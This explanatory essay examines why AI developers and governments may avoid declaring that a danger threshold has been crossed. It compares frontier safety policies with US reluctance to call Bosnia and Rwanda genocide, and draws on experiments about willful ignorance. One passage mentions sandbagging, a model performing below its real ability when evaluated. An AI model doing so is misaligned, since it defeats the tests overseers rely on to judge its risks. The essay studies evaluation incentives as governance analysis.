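# Incentives to avoid declaring that an AI capability threshold has been crossed

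## What it means to declare that a threshold has been crossed

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. One example is the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, have each published a frontier safety policy, a document that sets such thresholds and describes what the company will do when a model reaches them.

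A threshold has no effect until someone makes a determination, an official conclusion that a model has reached it. At all three companies, employees make this determination, and the company then pays for the safeguards, delays the release or stops the training. A developer therefore has a reason to prefer concluding that its model has not yet reached the threshold.

The 1948 Genocide Convention created a similar arrangement by obliging states to prevent and punish genocide. A government that calls a massacre in progress genocide invites the question of what it will do about it. The comparison is useful partly because officials have argued over the word for decades and left memoranda and testimony, whereas Anthropic published the first version of its policy only in September 2023.

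### Genocide: the definition, the duty and the finding

The Polish lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in 1944 and campaigned for a treaty against the crime. The UN General Assembly adopted one in 1948, the *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*. In Article I, the states that join confirm that genocide is a crime under international law, in peacetime and in wartime, and "undertake to prevent and to punish" it.

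Article II of the Genocide Convention defines genocide as any of five acts against people who share a nationality, ethnicity, race or religion, if the perpetrator has the "intent to destroy, in whole or in part", their group "as such". The acts are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically, taking measures to stop births within it, and forcibly moving its children to another group. Killings without that intent do not meet the definition, however many people die.

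*By Any Other Name*, a 2019 study by Buchwald and Keith published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, traced how the American government has applied the legal definition of genocide. Several of the definition's terms exclude cases that most people would call genocide. It does not cover political and social groups, so although the Khmer Rouge may have caused nearly two million deaths in Cambodia, only its attacks on groups such as the Cham Muslims and the ethnic Vietnamese clearly fit. International courts read "destroy" as physical or biological destruction, so driving a group out of a territory does not qualify by itself. "In part" means a substantial part, and lawyers can disagree about what is substantial even when they agree on every fact of the killing.

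Intent is the hardest part of genocide to establish. Few perpetrators state it, so investigators have to infer it from their actions. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, does not infer genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct unless it is the only reasonable inference, and it requires "fully conclusive" evidence. A government does not have to meet a court's standard before making a public statement, but Buchwald and Keith add that other countries might discount American statements that rest on a noticeably lower one.

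In the United States, the Secretary of State normally makes the finding of genocide. The State Department's policy bureaus gather the facts, and its intelligence bureau and lawyers compare them with Article II of the Genocide Convention, usually without much involvement from other agencies. There is no written procedure, no rule for which atrocities should start the process, and no legal requirement that the government announce a conclusion. Between the end of the Cold War and 2019, the department publicly found genocide in at least five situations: Bosnia, Rwanda, Iraq, the Darfur region of Sudan, and the areas that the Islamic State (ISIS) controlled. Most of these findings took months. Buchwald and Keith count about five months from the first internal discussions to the statement on Darfur, and as many as sixteen for ISIS.

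The US government reads the Genocide Convention as creating no particular legal consequences for the United States when genocide takes place in a foreign country. On that reading, an American finding of genocide does not create a legal duty to intervene, though people often assume it does. But the finding leads people to expect, on moral and political grounds, that the government will act. That expectation can deter officials from making the finding much as a legal duty would.

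### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

The AI policies are built on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model has a given capability, then given safeguards will be in place. The company agrees to the safeguards beforehand, without having to predict when the capability will arrive, and has to put them in place only when the condition, or trigger, is met.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy defined capability levels and the protections each required. In it, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. It called the sets of protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A rewrite in February 2026 loosened the link between capability levels and pausing.

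OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. A new frontier model first goes through automated tests, and for each test OpenAI has set in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. The committee can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve attacks on the model by human experts or a study in a biology laboratory. The scores alone don't decide the outcome, because the determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

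Whether testers find that a model has crossed a threshold depends heavily on elicitation, the effort they put into drawing out the model's best performance. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse a dangerous request and gives them the best available software tools, but it still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Google uses a similar sequence but adds an earlier alert. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets lower "alert thresholds" meant to be triggered before a model reaches those levels. An alert leads to a closer assessment. If the model still seems far from the critical level and its risks seem acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold. In April 2026 it also introduced Tracked Capability Levels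 for less extreme risks, with lighter requirements.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 lists four capability thresholds and commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it discusses whether it believes it has crossed them. The ASLs now refer only to existing protections. For future models, the company prefers to describe the safety argument a developer should be able to make, because it found lists of specific controls "overly rigid".

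| Policy and levels | What the developer measures | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: four capability thresholds; ASLs name existing safeguards | Help with known and with novel chemical or biological weapons; potential for sabotage by a model with goals its makers did not intend; automation of research, for now AI research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead leans heavily on the risks other developers already impose | Planned safeguards for each threshold, described in Risk Reports; a promised delay only in certain competitive situations |
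| OpenAI: High and Critical | Biological and chemical capability; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | The Safety Advisory Group assesses and recommends; company leadership takes the final decision; a board committee oversees it | High: security controls during development and safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well, and a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |
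| Google: Critical Capability Levels | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; acceleration or automation of AI research | An internal "governance function", which the policy does not name, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Safeguards and a safety case before external release, and before high-risk internal use for the AI research levels; a recommended level of security |

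*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) described a safety case under Google's policy as a detailed analysis showing how the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level.

Some entries in the last column of the table are much firmer than others. OpenAI uses the word "halt" for its Critical level. Google's security levels are recommendations, and the company may judge that its existing security is adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. Anthropic separates its own plans from a list of more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

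A finding that a model has *not* reached a threshold also has consequences. Under Google's policy, if the assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the levels, Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment. Such a finding therefore works as a clearance, which is useful to a developer that wants to release the model.

Frontier safety policies change quickly. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that a new version was coming. These policies are also no longer purely private promises. GovAI describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a companion document explaining how its practices align with the Californian and European rules.

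### Strategic non-designation, honest doubt and error

Strategic non-designation means withholding a determination because of the duties it would bring, even though the evidence would support making it. In counterfactual terms, the same officials, looking at the same evidence, would have made the determination if it had brought no duties.

Reluctance alone does not meet the definition, because a reluctant person may still be right that the threshold has not been crossed. For example, a diplomat may dread the consequences of saying "genocide" and still be right that the evidence of intent is too weak. Similarly, an executive may badly want to release a model that really is below the threshold.

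Honest doubt means holding back from a declaration because the evidence does not settle whether the threshold has been crossed. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, a threshold for automating AI research. In the same statement it conceded that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, so as not to rely on those assessments alone. Taken at face value, this is honest doubt. But the statement alone, like nearly any of its kind, cannot show how the company would have resolved that doubt if declaring a crossing had no consequences for it.

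Doubt can also lead people to disagree about the same events. US Secretary of State Colin Powell declared in 2004 that genocide had taken place in Darfur. The following year, a UN commission of inquiry reported that the atrocities were horrific but that it had insufficient evidence to call them genocide. Because the definition of genocide depends on intent, which has to be inferred, two careful bodies can reach different conclusions without either hiding anything.

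A company may also fail to declare a crossing through simple error, when the evidence is misleading or somebody misreads it, and nobody is trying to influence the result. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, in October 2024, it admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that this had led it to underestimate its models by much, and there is no sign that it missed a threshold as a result. But a weak test can produce a low score for a dangerous model, and a company that believes the score will report in good faith that the model is safe.

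These cases all look alike from outside, because the public sees only that no one has applied the label to the model or the massacre. Telling them apart requires evidence about what the decision-makers knew, what they thought a finding would oblige them to do, and whether they held convenient and inconvenient evidence to the same standard. Mixed cases are also likely. For example, a team that would rather not find a dangerous capability may stop testing early, leaving it with real doubt that the incentive helped produce.

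### Where the comparison breaks down

A state that makes a genocide finding is usually judging someone else's actions, often in a place its investigators cannot enter. To study Darfur, the State Department sent a team to interview refugees across the border in Chad. An AI developer has less excuse for ignorance, because it is judging its own model and can examine it whenever it likes. But outsiders have less evidence about an unreleased model than about a massacre, because they cannot test the model without the company's permission, while refugees and journalists can describe a massacre whatever a government says about it.

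A capability finding also differs from a genocide determination because a capability can soon be tested again with better tools, while genocide depends on intent, which investigators can only reconstruct after the fact. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on September 1 that Astra had reached that level, 25 days after the first announcement, which is fast compared with genocide determinations.

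Retesting has limits, though. Passing a test proves that a model has a capability, but a model that has it may still fail if the testers don't find a way to elicit it. A model may also perform below its real ability when under evaluation, which OpenAI calls "sandbagging" and lists among the problems it is studying. And some thresholds depend on more than whether a model can do a task. Anthropic will consider its research threshold met if, among other possibilities, AI progress runs at double the rate expected without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the difference. To apply that test, the company has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without that help. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

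A genocide finding comes after atrocities have begun, and courts and historians may later show that a government was wrong to withhold it. But if the policy works, a capability finding comes before anyone has been hurt. If a developer wrongly fails to declare that a model has crossed the threshold, and no attacker exploits the model, the mistake may never be discovered.

Under the Genocide Convention, genocide itself triggers a state's duties, so the state has the same treaty obligations whether or not it says that genocide is occurring, however it interprets them. In the AI policies, the trigger is often the developer's own conclusion. Anthropic's research threshold is met "if we determine" that the conditions hold. Anthropic has to commission an outside review of a Risk Report only if the company's trust asks for one, or if the public version of the report is heavily redacted and Anthropic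 concludes that a model has crossed that threshold. OpenAI's policy depends less on a formal conclusion in one respect, because OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards when a model merely appears likely to cross a threshold.

Finally, a developer can amend the duties it set for itself. No single state can rewrite the Genocide Convention, and according to Buchwald and Keith, governments have come to treat its definition as nearly sacred. A state can still adjust its own interpretation, as the US Senate did when it specified that "in part" meant "in substantial part". Anthropic can change its policy if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a revision and the board approves it after consulting the company's trust. Google reserves the right to change its approach as it learns more. This freedom is useful because the science of testing models is young, and a threshold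 written in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But it also lets a developer avoid declaring that a threshold has been crossed and change what that declaration would require, which a foreign minister deciding whether to declare a genocide cannot do.

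## How a costly duty changes the way evidence is judged

People who decide whether an AI model has crossed a threshold usually know how burdensome a positive finding will be. That knowledge can affect how much evidence they look for and how much they require before making the finding. A simple numerical model shows how both effects can occur without anyone lying. Its numbers are only illustrative and don't come from any study of governments or AI companies.

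### A model of the decision

Suppose one person, the judge, must decide whether to declare a crossing and assigns probability p to the crossing being real. Declaring places a burden C on the judge. For an AI developer, C is the safeguards and the delay, and for a government it might be pressure to send money or troops. If the crossing is real, declaring averts a harm L. Most of that harm would fall on other people, and the judge would bear only a share s. A judge who wrongly stays silent would be found out with probability q and then suffer a loss R through lawsuits, lost trust or disgrace. Declaring may also bring the judge a benefit B, such as a reputation for caution.

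If there was no crossing, silence costs nothing. If there was one, the judge can expect to lose sL + qR. The expected cost of silence is therefore p(sL + qR), while declaring costs C − B either way. The judge does better by declaring when

p > (C − B) / (sL + qR)

Society bears the whole harm, and B and R are the judge's private gains and losses, so society is better off with a declaration when

p > C / L

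Let C = 10, L = 100, s = 0.1, q = 0.2, R = 25 and B = 0. Society's bar, the probability above which it wants a declaration, is 10/100, or 0.10. The judge's bar is 10/(10 + 5), or about 0.67. A judge who puts the probability of a crossing at 0.5 will stay silent, because silence has an expected cost to the judge of 7.5 and declaring costs 10. The expected cost of that silence to society is 50.

| Change to the example | Judge's bar | Society's bar |
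|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| The duty is cheaper (C = 2) | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Exposure is likelier and hurts more (q = 0.8, R = 50) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Declaring brings a benefit (B = 8) | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| The duty is more expensive (C = 20) | Above 1 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the judge would not declare a crossing even when certain of it. Reducing the duty's cost lowers both bars and narrows the range of beliefs over which the judge and society disagree from 57 percentage points to 11, but the judge's bar remains almost seven times as high as society's. Raising the cost of exposure lowers the judge's bar to 0.20 without reducing the duty's cost. A benefit B also lowers the judge's bar, but if B is above 8.5, that bar falls below society's and the judge declares crossings too readily.

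The model treats a declaration as a purely practical choice, but under a treaty or safety policy it is usually a finding of fact. An honest judge might insist on being 90% sure before making any finding, whatever the consequences. At p = 0.6, neither this judge nor the one in the original example, whose bar is 0.67, would declare, so nobody could tell them apart by their silence. If the duty became less burdensome, with C = 2, the second judge would declare and the honest one still would not. This is the counterfactual in the definition of strategic non-designation, and it suggests looking for cases in which the burden changed while the evidence stayed the same.

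### Why a judge may prefer not to test

The judge can also have a reason to refuse a free test. In an example with the original numbers, the judge puts the chance of a crossing at 0.3, and a test would move that belief to 0.5 or 0.1 with equal probability. A rule requires the judge to declare a crossing whenever that belief is 0.4 or higher.

Without the test, the judge stays silent at an expected cost of 0.3 × 15 = 4.5. With the test, there is an even chance of a compulsory declaration, which costs the judge 10, and an even chance of staying silent at a belief of 0.1, which has an expected cost of 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. The average is 5.75, so testing leaves the judge 1.25 worse off. Society's expected cost falls from 30 to 10, because the declaration costs it 10 in the first case and the expected harm is 0.1 × 100 = 10 in the second.

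The test is unwelcome to the judge because the rule requires a declaration after a bad result. A judge who was free to ignore the result would stay silent even at 0.5, and would expect to lose 4.5 with or without the test. Society gains from the test only because a bad result forces a declaration. If the judge declared at 0.3 without testing, society would also lose 10.

So a rule gives the judge a reason not to test if it is strict about what happens after a bad result but lets the judge decide whether to test. In this example, a penalty of more than 1.25 for skipping the test would remove that reason.

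Dropping the rule might not solve the problem, because tests leave records. Suppose a worrying result on file raises the chance of exposure from 0.2 to 0.8. After such a result, the judge would declare a crossing at any probability above 10/(10 + 20), or 0.33. A judge who put the probability at 0.5 would then declare out of self-protection, and the expected loss from testing would again be 5.75.

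### Do people avoid knowing?

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) introduced the experiment that most later work on this question follows. In this version of the dictator game, one player chose between two ways of paying themselves and an anonymous partner. Option A paid the chooser $6 and the partner $1, while option B paid them $5 each. When choosers could see all the payments, 74% chose the fair option, B.

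In a second version, players still knew that they would get $6 from A and $5 from B, but not what their partner would get. The partner's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both. Players could click a button to find out for free. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44% did not click, and 86% of those who stayed ignorant took the $6.

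Players in the original experiment may have stayed ignorant because clicking took a little effort and delayed the payment, or because people feel less guilty about harm they cause by not doing something. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, addressed both possibilities with a paper version. Players had to open one of two folders, one revealing the partner's payments and the other hiding them, so staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. The experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. The folder that hid the payments was opened by 53% of players. When the two players' interests conflicted, 22% made the fair choice, compared with 78% when everyone could see the payments. In the original experiment, these figures were 37% and 74%. Larson and Capra's percentages are rough because they recruited only 54 students, half of whom made decisions.

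Pooled studies show the same pattern, though with a smaller effect on behavior. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people received the information automatically. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combined 14 studies and found that 45% of participants stayed ignorant, almost exactly the original result.

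But the rate in those 14 studies ranged from 16% to 73%, and small design details seem to matter. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which ignorance was most common when it was the default, less common when people had to choose actively, and least common when the default was to reveal the information. One research team's first attempt did not reproduce the full pattern. *Strategic Ignorance with Third-Party Information Provision* (2023), the research plan filed before the team's second attempt, reports that the rise in selfish choices among the first 116 pairs was not statistically significant (p = 0.148). The team had lost about half of its recruits before the experiment started, and it had put the choice about information on a separate screen, which may have made that choice harder to overlook.

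People may have different reasons for not looking. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many of their players behaved fairly mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Ignorance lets such people take the money and keep a good opinion of themselves. Spiekermann describes another possibility, that some people think they owe a sacrifice only when they know somebody will otherwise suffer. An official with that view might sincerely believe that no duty exists until someone makes the finding, and see nothing evasive in not investigating.

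Many people who fail to look at information are not avoiding it strategically. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2021) added a control group in which the larger payment went to a third person instead of the decision-maker. These participants had nothing to gain by staying ignorant, yet many still did not look. Comparing the two groups across four studies with 4,626 people in total, Exley and Kessler estimated that a wish to protect one's image explained at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance in the standard experiment. The rest might come from laziness, inattention, confusion, a dislike of bad news, or a dislike of weighing one person's interests against another's.

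This matters for judging a company or a government, because even in an experiment designed to tempt people into strategic ignorance, most of the ignorance may have had other causes. Inattention is a weaker excuse for an organization that employs people to run tests, although large organizations overlook things too. The experiments also involve strangers, small sums and a single choice, so their percentages can't be applied to executives or diplomats. They do show that some people will turn down free information because of what it might oblige them to do.

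### Do people judge unwelcome evidence more harshly?

Someone who can't avoid the evidence can still discount it. *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) studied this with advisers who had to recommend one of two products to a client. Product A was an urn with three $2 balls and two worthless ones. Product B was equally likely to be a good urn, with four $2 balls out of five, or a bad one, with two. Each adviser saw one ball drawn from product B and earned a 15-cent commission for recommending a particular product.

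A worthless ball raised the probability that B was the bad urn from 50% to 75%. That was enough to make A the better recommendation, but it wasn't conclusive, so an adviser who earned a commission for recommending B had a reason to tell themselves that one ball doesn't prove much.

The experimenters varied only the order in which advisers learned things. Among the 213 advisers whose commission conflicted with the evidence, 79% of those who learned about the commission first recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62% of those who saw the ball first. When there was no conflict, the order made no significant difference. In a further test, advisers who saw the commission and the ball on the same screen behaved like those who had seen the commission first. Multiplying the stakes by 10 or 100 did not significantly change the effect, although those samples were smaller. Lai, Wang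 and Yang (2026), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, have registered a laboratory replication.

Seeing the evidence first helped, but a majority of those advisers still gave the advice that paid them more. AI company staff can hardly ever have this advantage, because before they run any tests they know from the company's own policy what burdens a bad result will impose.

When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia let advisers choose the order, 45% of those who said they worked in finance or law asked to see the commission first, as did 55% of a general online sample. Among online participants, 41% paid when seeing the commission first cost a third of the commission, and 30% paid when seeing the evidence first cost the same amount. So a fair number of people seem to know that money will affect their judgment, and some of them will give up part of it to judge more honestly.

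People can also adjust the standard they apply to the facts. Spiekermann recounts an experiment by the economist James Konow in which pairs of people each stuffed ten envelopes. Konow credited one member of each pair with more money per envelope and told both that the difference was arbitrary. The better-paid member then divided the joint earnings and kept 59% on average. The same people then divided money between two strangers in the same position. They had nothing to gain, but on average they still gave more to the better-paid stranger. Participants who had never divided money for themselves split the strangers' money equally. Some people in the first group seem to have come to believe in the rule that had benefited them, though Spiekermann concedes that they may just have identified with the better-paid stranger.

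Political beliefs offer a less controlled example. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) found that people doubted a problem more when they disliked the proposed solution. Three of its studies found that Republicans' skepticism about environmental science might come partly from their dislike of the usual remedies for environmental problems. A fourth found a similar pattern in how supporters of gun control viewed crime.

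The best evidence from real verdicts comes from London's central criminal court, the Old Bailey. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, studied its records from 1772 to 1871, when England abolished the death penalty for one offense after another. They compared the change in verdicts for the affected offenses with the change for others over the same years. According to the American Economic Association's *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018), abolition raised the chance of a conviction by 22 percentage points. Convictions also rose by about 5 points when the American Revolution stopped Britain from shipping convicts across the Atlantic, and both increases lasted.

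Jurors had to decide whether the defendant had committed the crime, which doesn't depend on the penalty. They didn't face the penalty themselves. They presumably acquitted out of mercy, which means that a harsh consequence can raise the standard of proof even when the people judging have nothing to lose. An AI safety team could similarly hesitate over a finding because it would hurt colleagues who have worked on the model for a year.

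### Telling avoidance from honest doubt

Outsiders can look at how a decision was made and ask whether honest doubt would have produced the same behavior.

Delay is suspicious when it lasts longer than the uncertainty can explain. Officials who are honestly unsure can usually say what they are waiting for, such as interviews with survivors or a laboratory result, and they decide reasonably soon after they get it. The length of a delay means little by itself. The State Department took much longer over ISIS than over Darfur, but that could reflect harder legal questions or worse access to witnesses. Delay is more suspicious if the evidence has stopped changing and officials still don't decide, or if they decide only once the consequences have become less burdensome. An AI company would be doing the same if it kept running follow-up tests that measured nothing new while it went ahead with the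 release.

The sign that best fits the definition of strategic non-designation is a standard of proof that rises with the burden of the duties a finding would trigger. Detecting it requires two cases with similar evidence and different consequences. The Old Bailey provided thousands of such cases, while AI companies have made only a handful of determinations. But within a single company, one can compare the evidence staff require to believe a reassuring test result with what they require to believe an alarming one. If they rerun only the tests with alarming results, or look for flaws only in those, the standard is uneven.

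It makes sense to want better evidence before a more costly step. In the model, society's bar is C/L, so it also rises with the cost, and a policy could openly adopt such a standard. The practice is much harder to defend when the question under the policy or treaty is one of fact, or when officials raise the standard without telling anyone.

Failing to investigate can also be a sign of avoidance. Spiekermann argues that people have "obligations of inquiry", meaning they ought to find something out if doing so is easy and could lead them to act better. On that view, a missing test is most suspicious when it would have been easy to run and its result could have changed the decision. But Exley and Kessler found that people also neglect to look when they have no stake in the answer, which is a reason for caution. The weak elicitation that Anthropic admitted to in 2024 is at least as consistent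 with an ordinary mistake as with avoidance, particularly since the company disclosed the problem itself. The evidence for avoidance is much stronger if someone proposed the test and a superior refused it after hearing what a bad result would require.

Finally, officials sometimes discuss the cost of a finding in the same document as the evidence for it. This proves that they had the cost in mind while judging the facts. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's single-screen test gives some reason to think that this can bias the judgment, but the document doesn't prove that it did. Leaders have to plan for the consequences of their decisions, so a memo that covers both subjects may just be thorough. The absence of such a document isn't reassuring either, since careful people can discuss the cost in person. Successive drafts are more useful than the final text. If the description of the evidence became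 weaker after someone raised the cost, and no new facts had arrived in the meantime, honest doubt probably doesn't explain the change.

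## How the United States avoided the word genocide in Bosnia and Rwanda

During the mass killings in Bosnia and Rwanda in the early 1990s, American officials discussed the problems that a finding of genocide would cause them. Many of their papers on Rwanda are now public, but fewer of those on Bosnia are, so the account of Bosnia depends more on interviews, leaks and the memories of officials who were overruled.

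### Bosnia and the phrase "acts of genocide"

War began in Bosnia in the spring of 1992, as Yugoslavia broke up. Bosnian Serb forces, with support from Serbia, killed Bosnian Muslims and drove others from their homes, a practice that became known as ethnic cleansing. In early August the newspaper *Newsday* reported that Serbs had executed or starved more than 1,000 civilians in two camps. Within days, television audiences saw emaciated prisoners behind barbed wire.

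President George H. W. Bush compared the pictures to the Holocaust but said he could not yet confirm that genocide was going on. His Secretary of State, James Baker, later wrote that no vital American interest had been at stake and that the Europeans needed to take responsibility. Buchwald and Keith describe an administration trying to hold off demands for military action. A State Department desk officer for Yugoslavia resigned that month and told *The Washington Post* that mid-level officials had often cut or softened reports of suffering to reduce the pressure to intervene.

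Lower-level officials kept pushing the department to use the word "genocide". Some mainly wanted it to tell the truth, some wanted to create a duty or public pressure to intervene, and others were preparing for trials. The interventionists wanted the United States to bomb Serb forces or to lift a UN arms embargo that kept weapons from the Bosnian Muslims. They also had an incentive to find genocide on thinner evidence than their superiors would accept.

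In December 1992 Lawrence Eagleburger, who had succeeded Baker, publicly named Serb leaders who he said were responsible for crimes against humanity. He seems to have decided to name them on the way to the conference where he spoke, and one lawyer involved recalled that the conclusion "just seemed obvious". But Eagleburger did not use the word "genocide". Two officials sent him a formal dissent arguing that the Serbs were committing genocide. He indicated that he found their memo persuasive, but he left the decision to Bill Clinton's incoming administration.

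Clinton's Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, used phrases such as "tantamount to genocide". In April 1993 Representative Frank McCloskey asked him for a clear yes or no on whether it was genocide, and Christopher promised to look into it. The department's Bosnia desk officer drafted a reply stating that ethnic cleansing "includes actions that meet the international definition of genocide". After consulting Christopher, senior staff did not approve the draft, and McCloskey got no answer. This account of the draft comes from Richard Johnson, a dissenter in the department who was not neutral, but it fits Christopher's public statements. In May he told Congress that there were atrocities "by all sides", and the department's acting head of human rights sent him a memo pointing out that Serb forces had committed the vast majority of the war crimes.

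The compromise phrase may have come out of a meeting that spring. A former official who was there told Buchwald and Keith that Christopher asked his head of policy planning whether the Serb atrocities were genocide. The man hesitated, then said they were probably "acts of genocide", and Christopher seemed to embrace the distinction. In October Christopher approved the phrase for a reply to McCloskey. He withdrew his approval after McCloskey published an article calling on him to resign, and the department did not send the reply until mid-November. On this account, the delay came mostly from a quarrel with a congressman rather than from doubts about the evidence.

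### Rwanda, April to June 1994

Rwanda's government, dominated by the Hutu majority, had agreed in 1993 to share power with rebels drawn mainly from the Tutsi minority. A small UN force was there to help carry out the agreement. On April 6, 1994, attackers shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president. Soldiers and militias were putting up roadblocks within an hour, according to Ferroggiaro (2001), who edited a collection of declassified documents for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. The soldiers and militias began killing Tutsi and moderate Hutu, and over about 100 days they killed at least half a million people, and by some estimates nearly a million.

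The Clinton administration was reluctant to get involved in Rwanda. American soldiers had died on a UN mission in Somalia six months earlier, and support in Congress for peacekeeping had collapsed. On April 11, 1994, Pentagon analysts predicted that "hundreds of thousands of deaths" would follow if the peace process failed, and that the United States would stay out until peace returned. The next day the State Department's intelligence bureau warned that a sudden UN withdrawal could lead to a bloodbath among the civilians the peacekeepers were protecting (Ferroggiaro, 2004, *The U.S. and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994*). On April 15 the department still told its UN diplomats to oppose any effort to keep the force in Rwanda. Belgium was already pulling out after the Presidential Guard murdered ten of its soldiers. On April 21 the Security Council voted to withdraw about 90% of the troops.

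Within days, American intelligence analysts were using the word "genocide", which officials avoided in public. On April 23 the CIA's daily report for policymakers mentioned "the genocide, which relief workers say is spreading south". On April 26 the State Department's analysts wrote of "genocide and partition" and cited a Red Cross estimate of at least 100,000 dead, and perhaps 500,000. On April 25 Donald Steinberg emailed colleagues on the National Security Council staff (*USG Actions on Rwanda*, 1994) to complain about news stories suggesting that the government was doing nothing. He conceded that its capacity to end the killing was "painfully limited".

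A State Department spokesperson told reporters on April 28 that the question of genocide, especially of intent, needed more study. In a memo dated the same day, department officials wrote that using the word could raise "the political expectation" that the government would do something. They noted that, for this reason, the Secretary of State had personally made the decisions about using it for the former Yugoslavia.

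The officials who handled the crisis from day to day had met to go over their options, and a Pentagon discussion paper of May 1 gave a blunter warning: "Be Careful. Legal at State was worried about this yesterday". A genocide finding, it said, could commit the government to "do something". The fuller wording discussed by Democracy Now!, an American news program, on the genocide's twentieth anniversary shows that the warning was a response to a proposal to call for an international investigation, so the staff who wrote it were wary of an inquiry as well as of the label. They were working-level staff, however, and the paper is better evidence of their mood than of Christopher's reasoning.

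In mid-May, Canada pushed for a special session of the UN Human Rights Commission, where American delegates would have to take a position on a resolution about genocide. State Department officials prepared a memo asking Christopher to let them say that "genocide has occurred". Joan Donoghue, the assistant legal adviser for African affairs, wrote the draft legal analysis, dated May 16. She found "little question" that genocidal acts had taken place and concluded that the killers had apparently intended to destroy the Tutsi in whole or in part. She added that an exact death toll was not critical to the conclusion. At about the same time, the department's intelligence bureau reported that 200,000 to 500,000 people were dead. It found "substantial, circumstantial evidence" against senior Rwandan officials and officers, and it did not think that the rebels had committed genocide.

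The final memo, which Buchwald and Keith date to May 20, made a weaker recommendation: officials should say publicly only that "acts of genocide" had occurred, while American delegates at international meetings could support resolutions that used "genocide" without qualification. The senders argued that the government would lose credibility if it avoided the label. Christopher approved the recommendation. It is unclear exactly how the wording was weakened. John Shattuck, the department's senior human rights official and one of the memo's senders, later wrote that he was "sickened by this debate over terminology".

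Some officials then backed away from even the phrase Christopher had approved. On May 24 the department told its delegation in Geneva to speak of "possible acts of genocide" and to say that the United States was waiting for a UN investigator's findings.

The administration began to abandon this position on June 10. *The New York Times* reported on its front page that the administration had told spokesmen not to call the killings genocide, in order to avoid moral pressure to stop them. At the State Department's briefing that day, the Reuters reporter Alan Elsner asked, "How many acts of genocide does it take to make genocide?" The spokeswoman, Christine Shelley, replied that she was not in a position to answer. That evening in Istanbul, Christopher told reporters that if there was "any particular magic in calling it genocide", he had "no hesitancy in saying that". He returned to the phrase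 "acts of genocide" in a speech on June 27, but on June 30 he told a Senate committee without qualification that genocide had taken place in both Rwanda and Bosnia. Four days later the rebels captured the capital, and their advance ended the genocide.

### Why the process lasted longer than the doubt

The government approved the phrase "acts of genocide" a little over six weeks after April 6. Christopher's remark in Istanbul and his Senate testimony came about nine and twelve weeks after that date. Buchwald and Keith report that, according to American officials, the process took far longer than any uncertainty in the analysis could justify.

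The documents show that Secretary of State Warren Christopher's lawyers had told him he had a "strong basis" for finding that the killers intended to destroy the Tutsi. The UN tribunal that later tried the perpetrators faced one real conceptual question, which was whether Hutu and Tutsi counted as distinct ethnic groups under the Genocide Convention. But State Department officials never raised that question, so it cannot have slowed them down.

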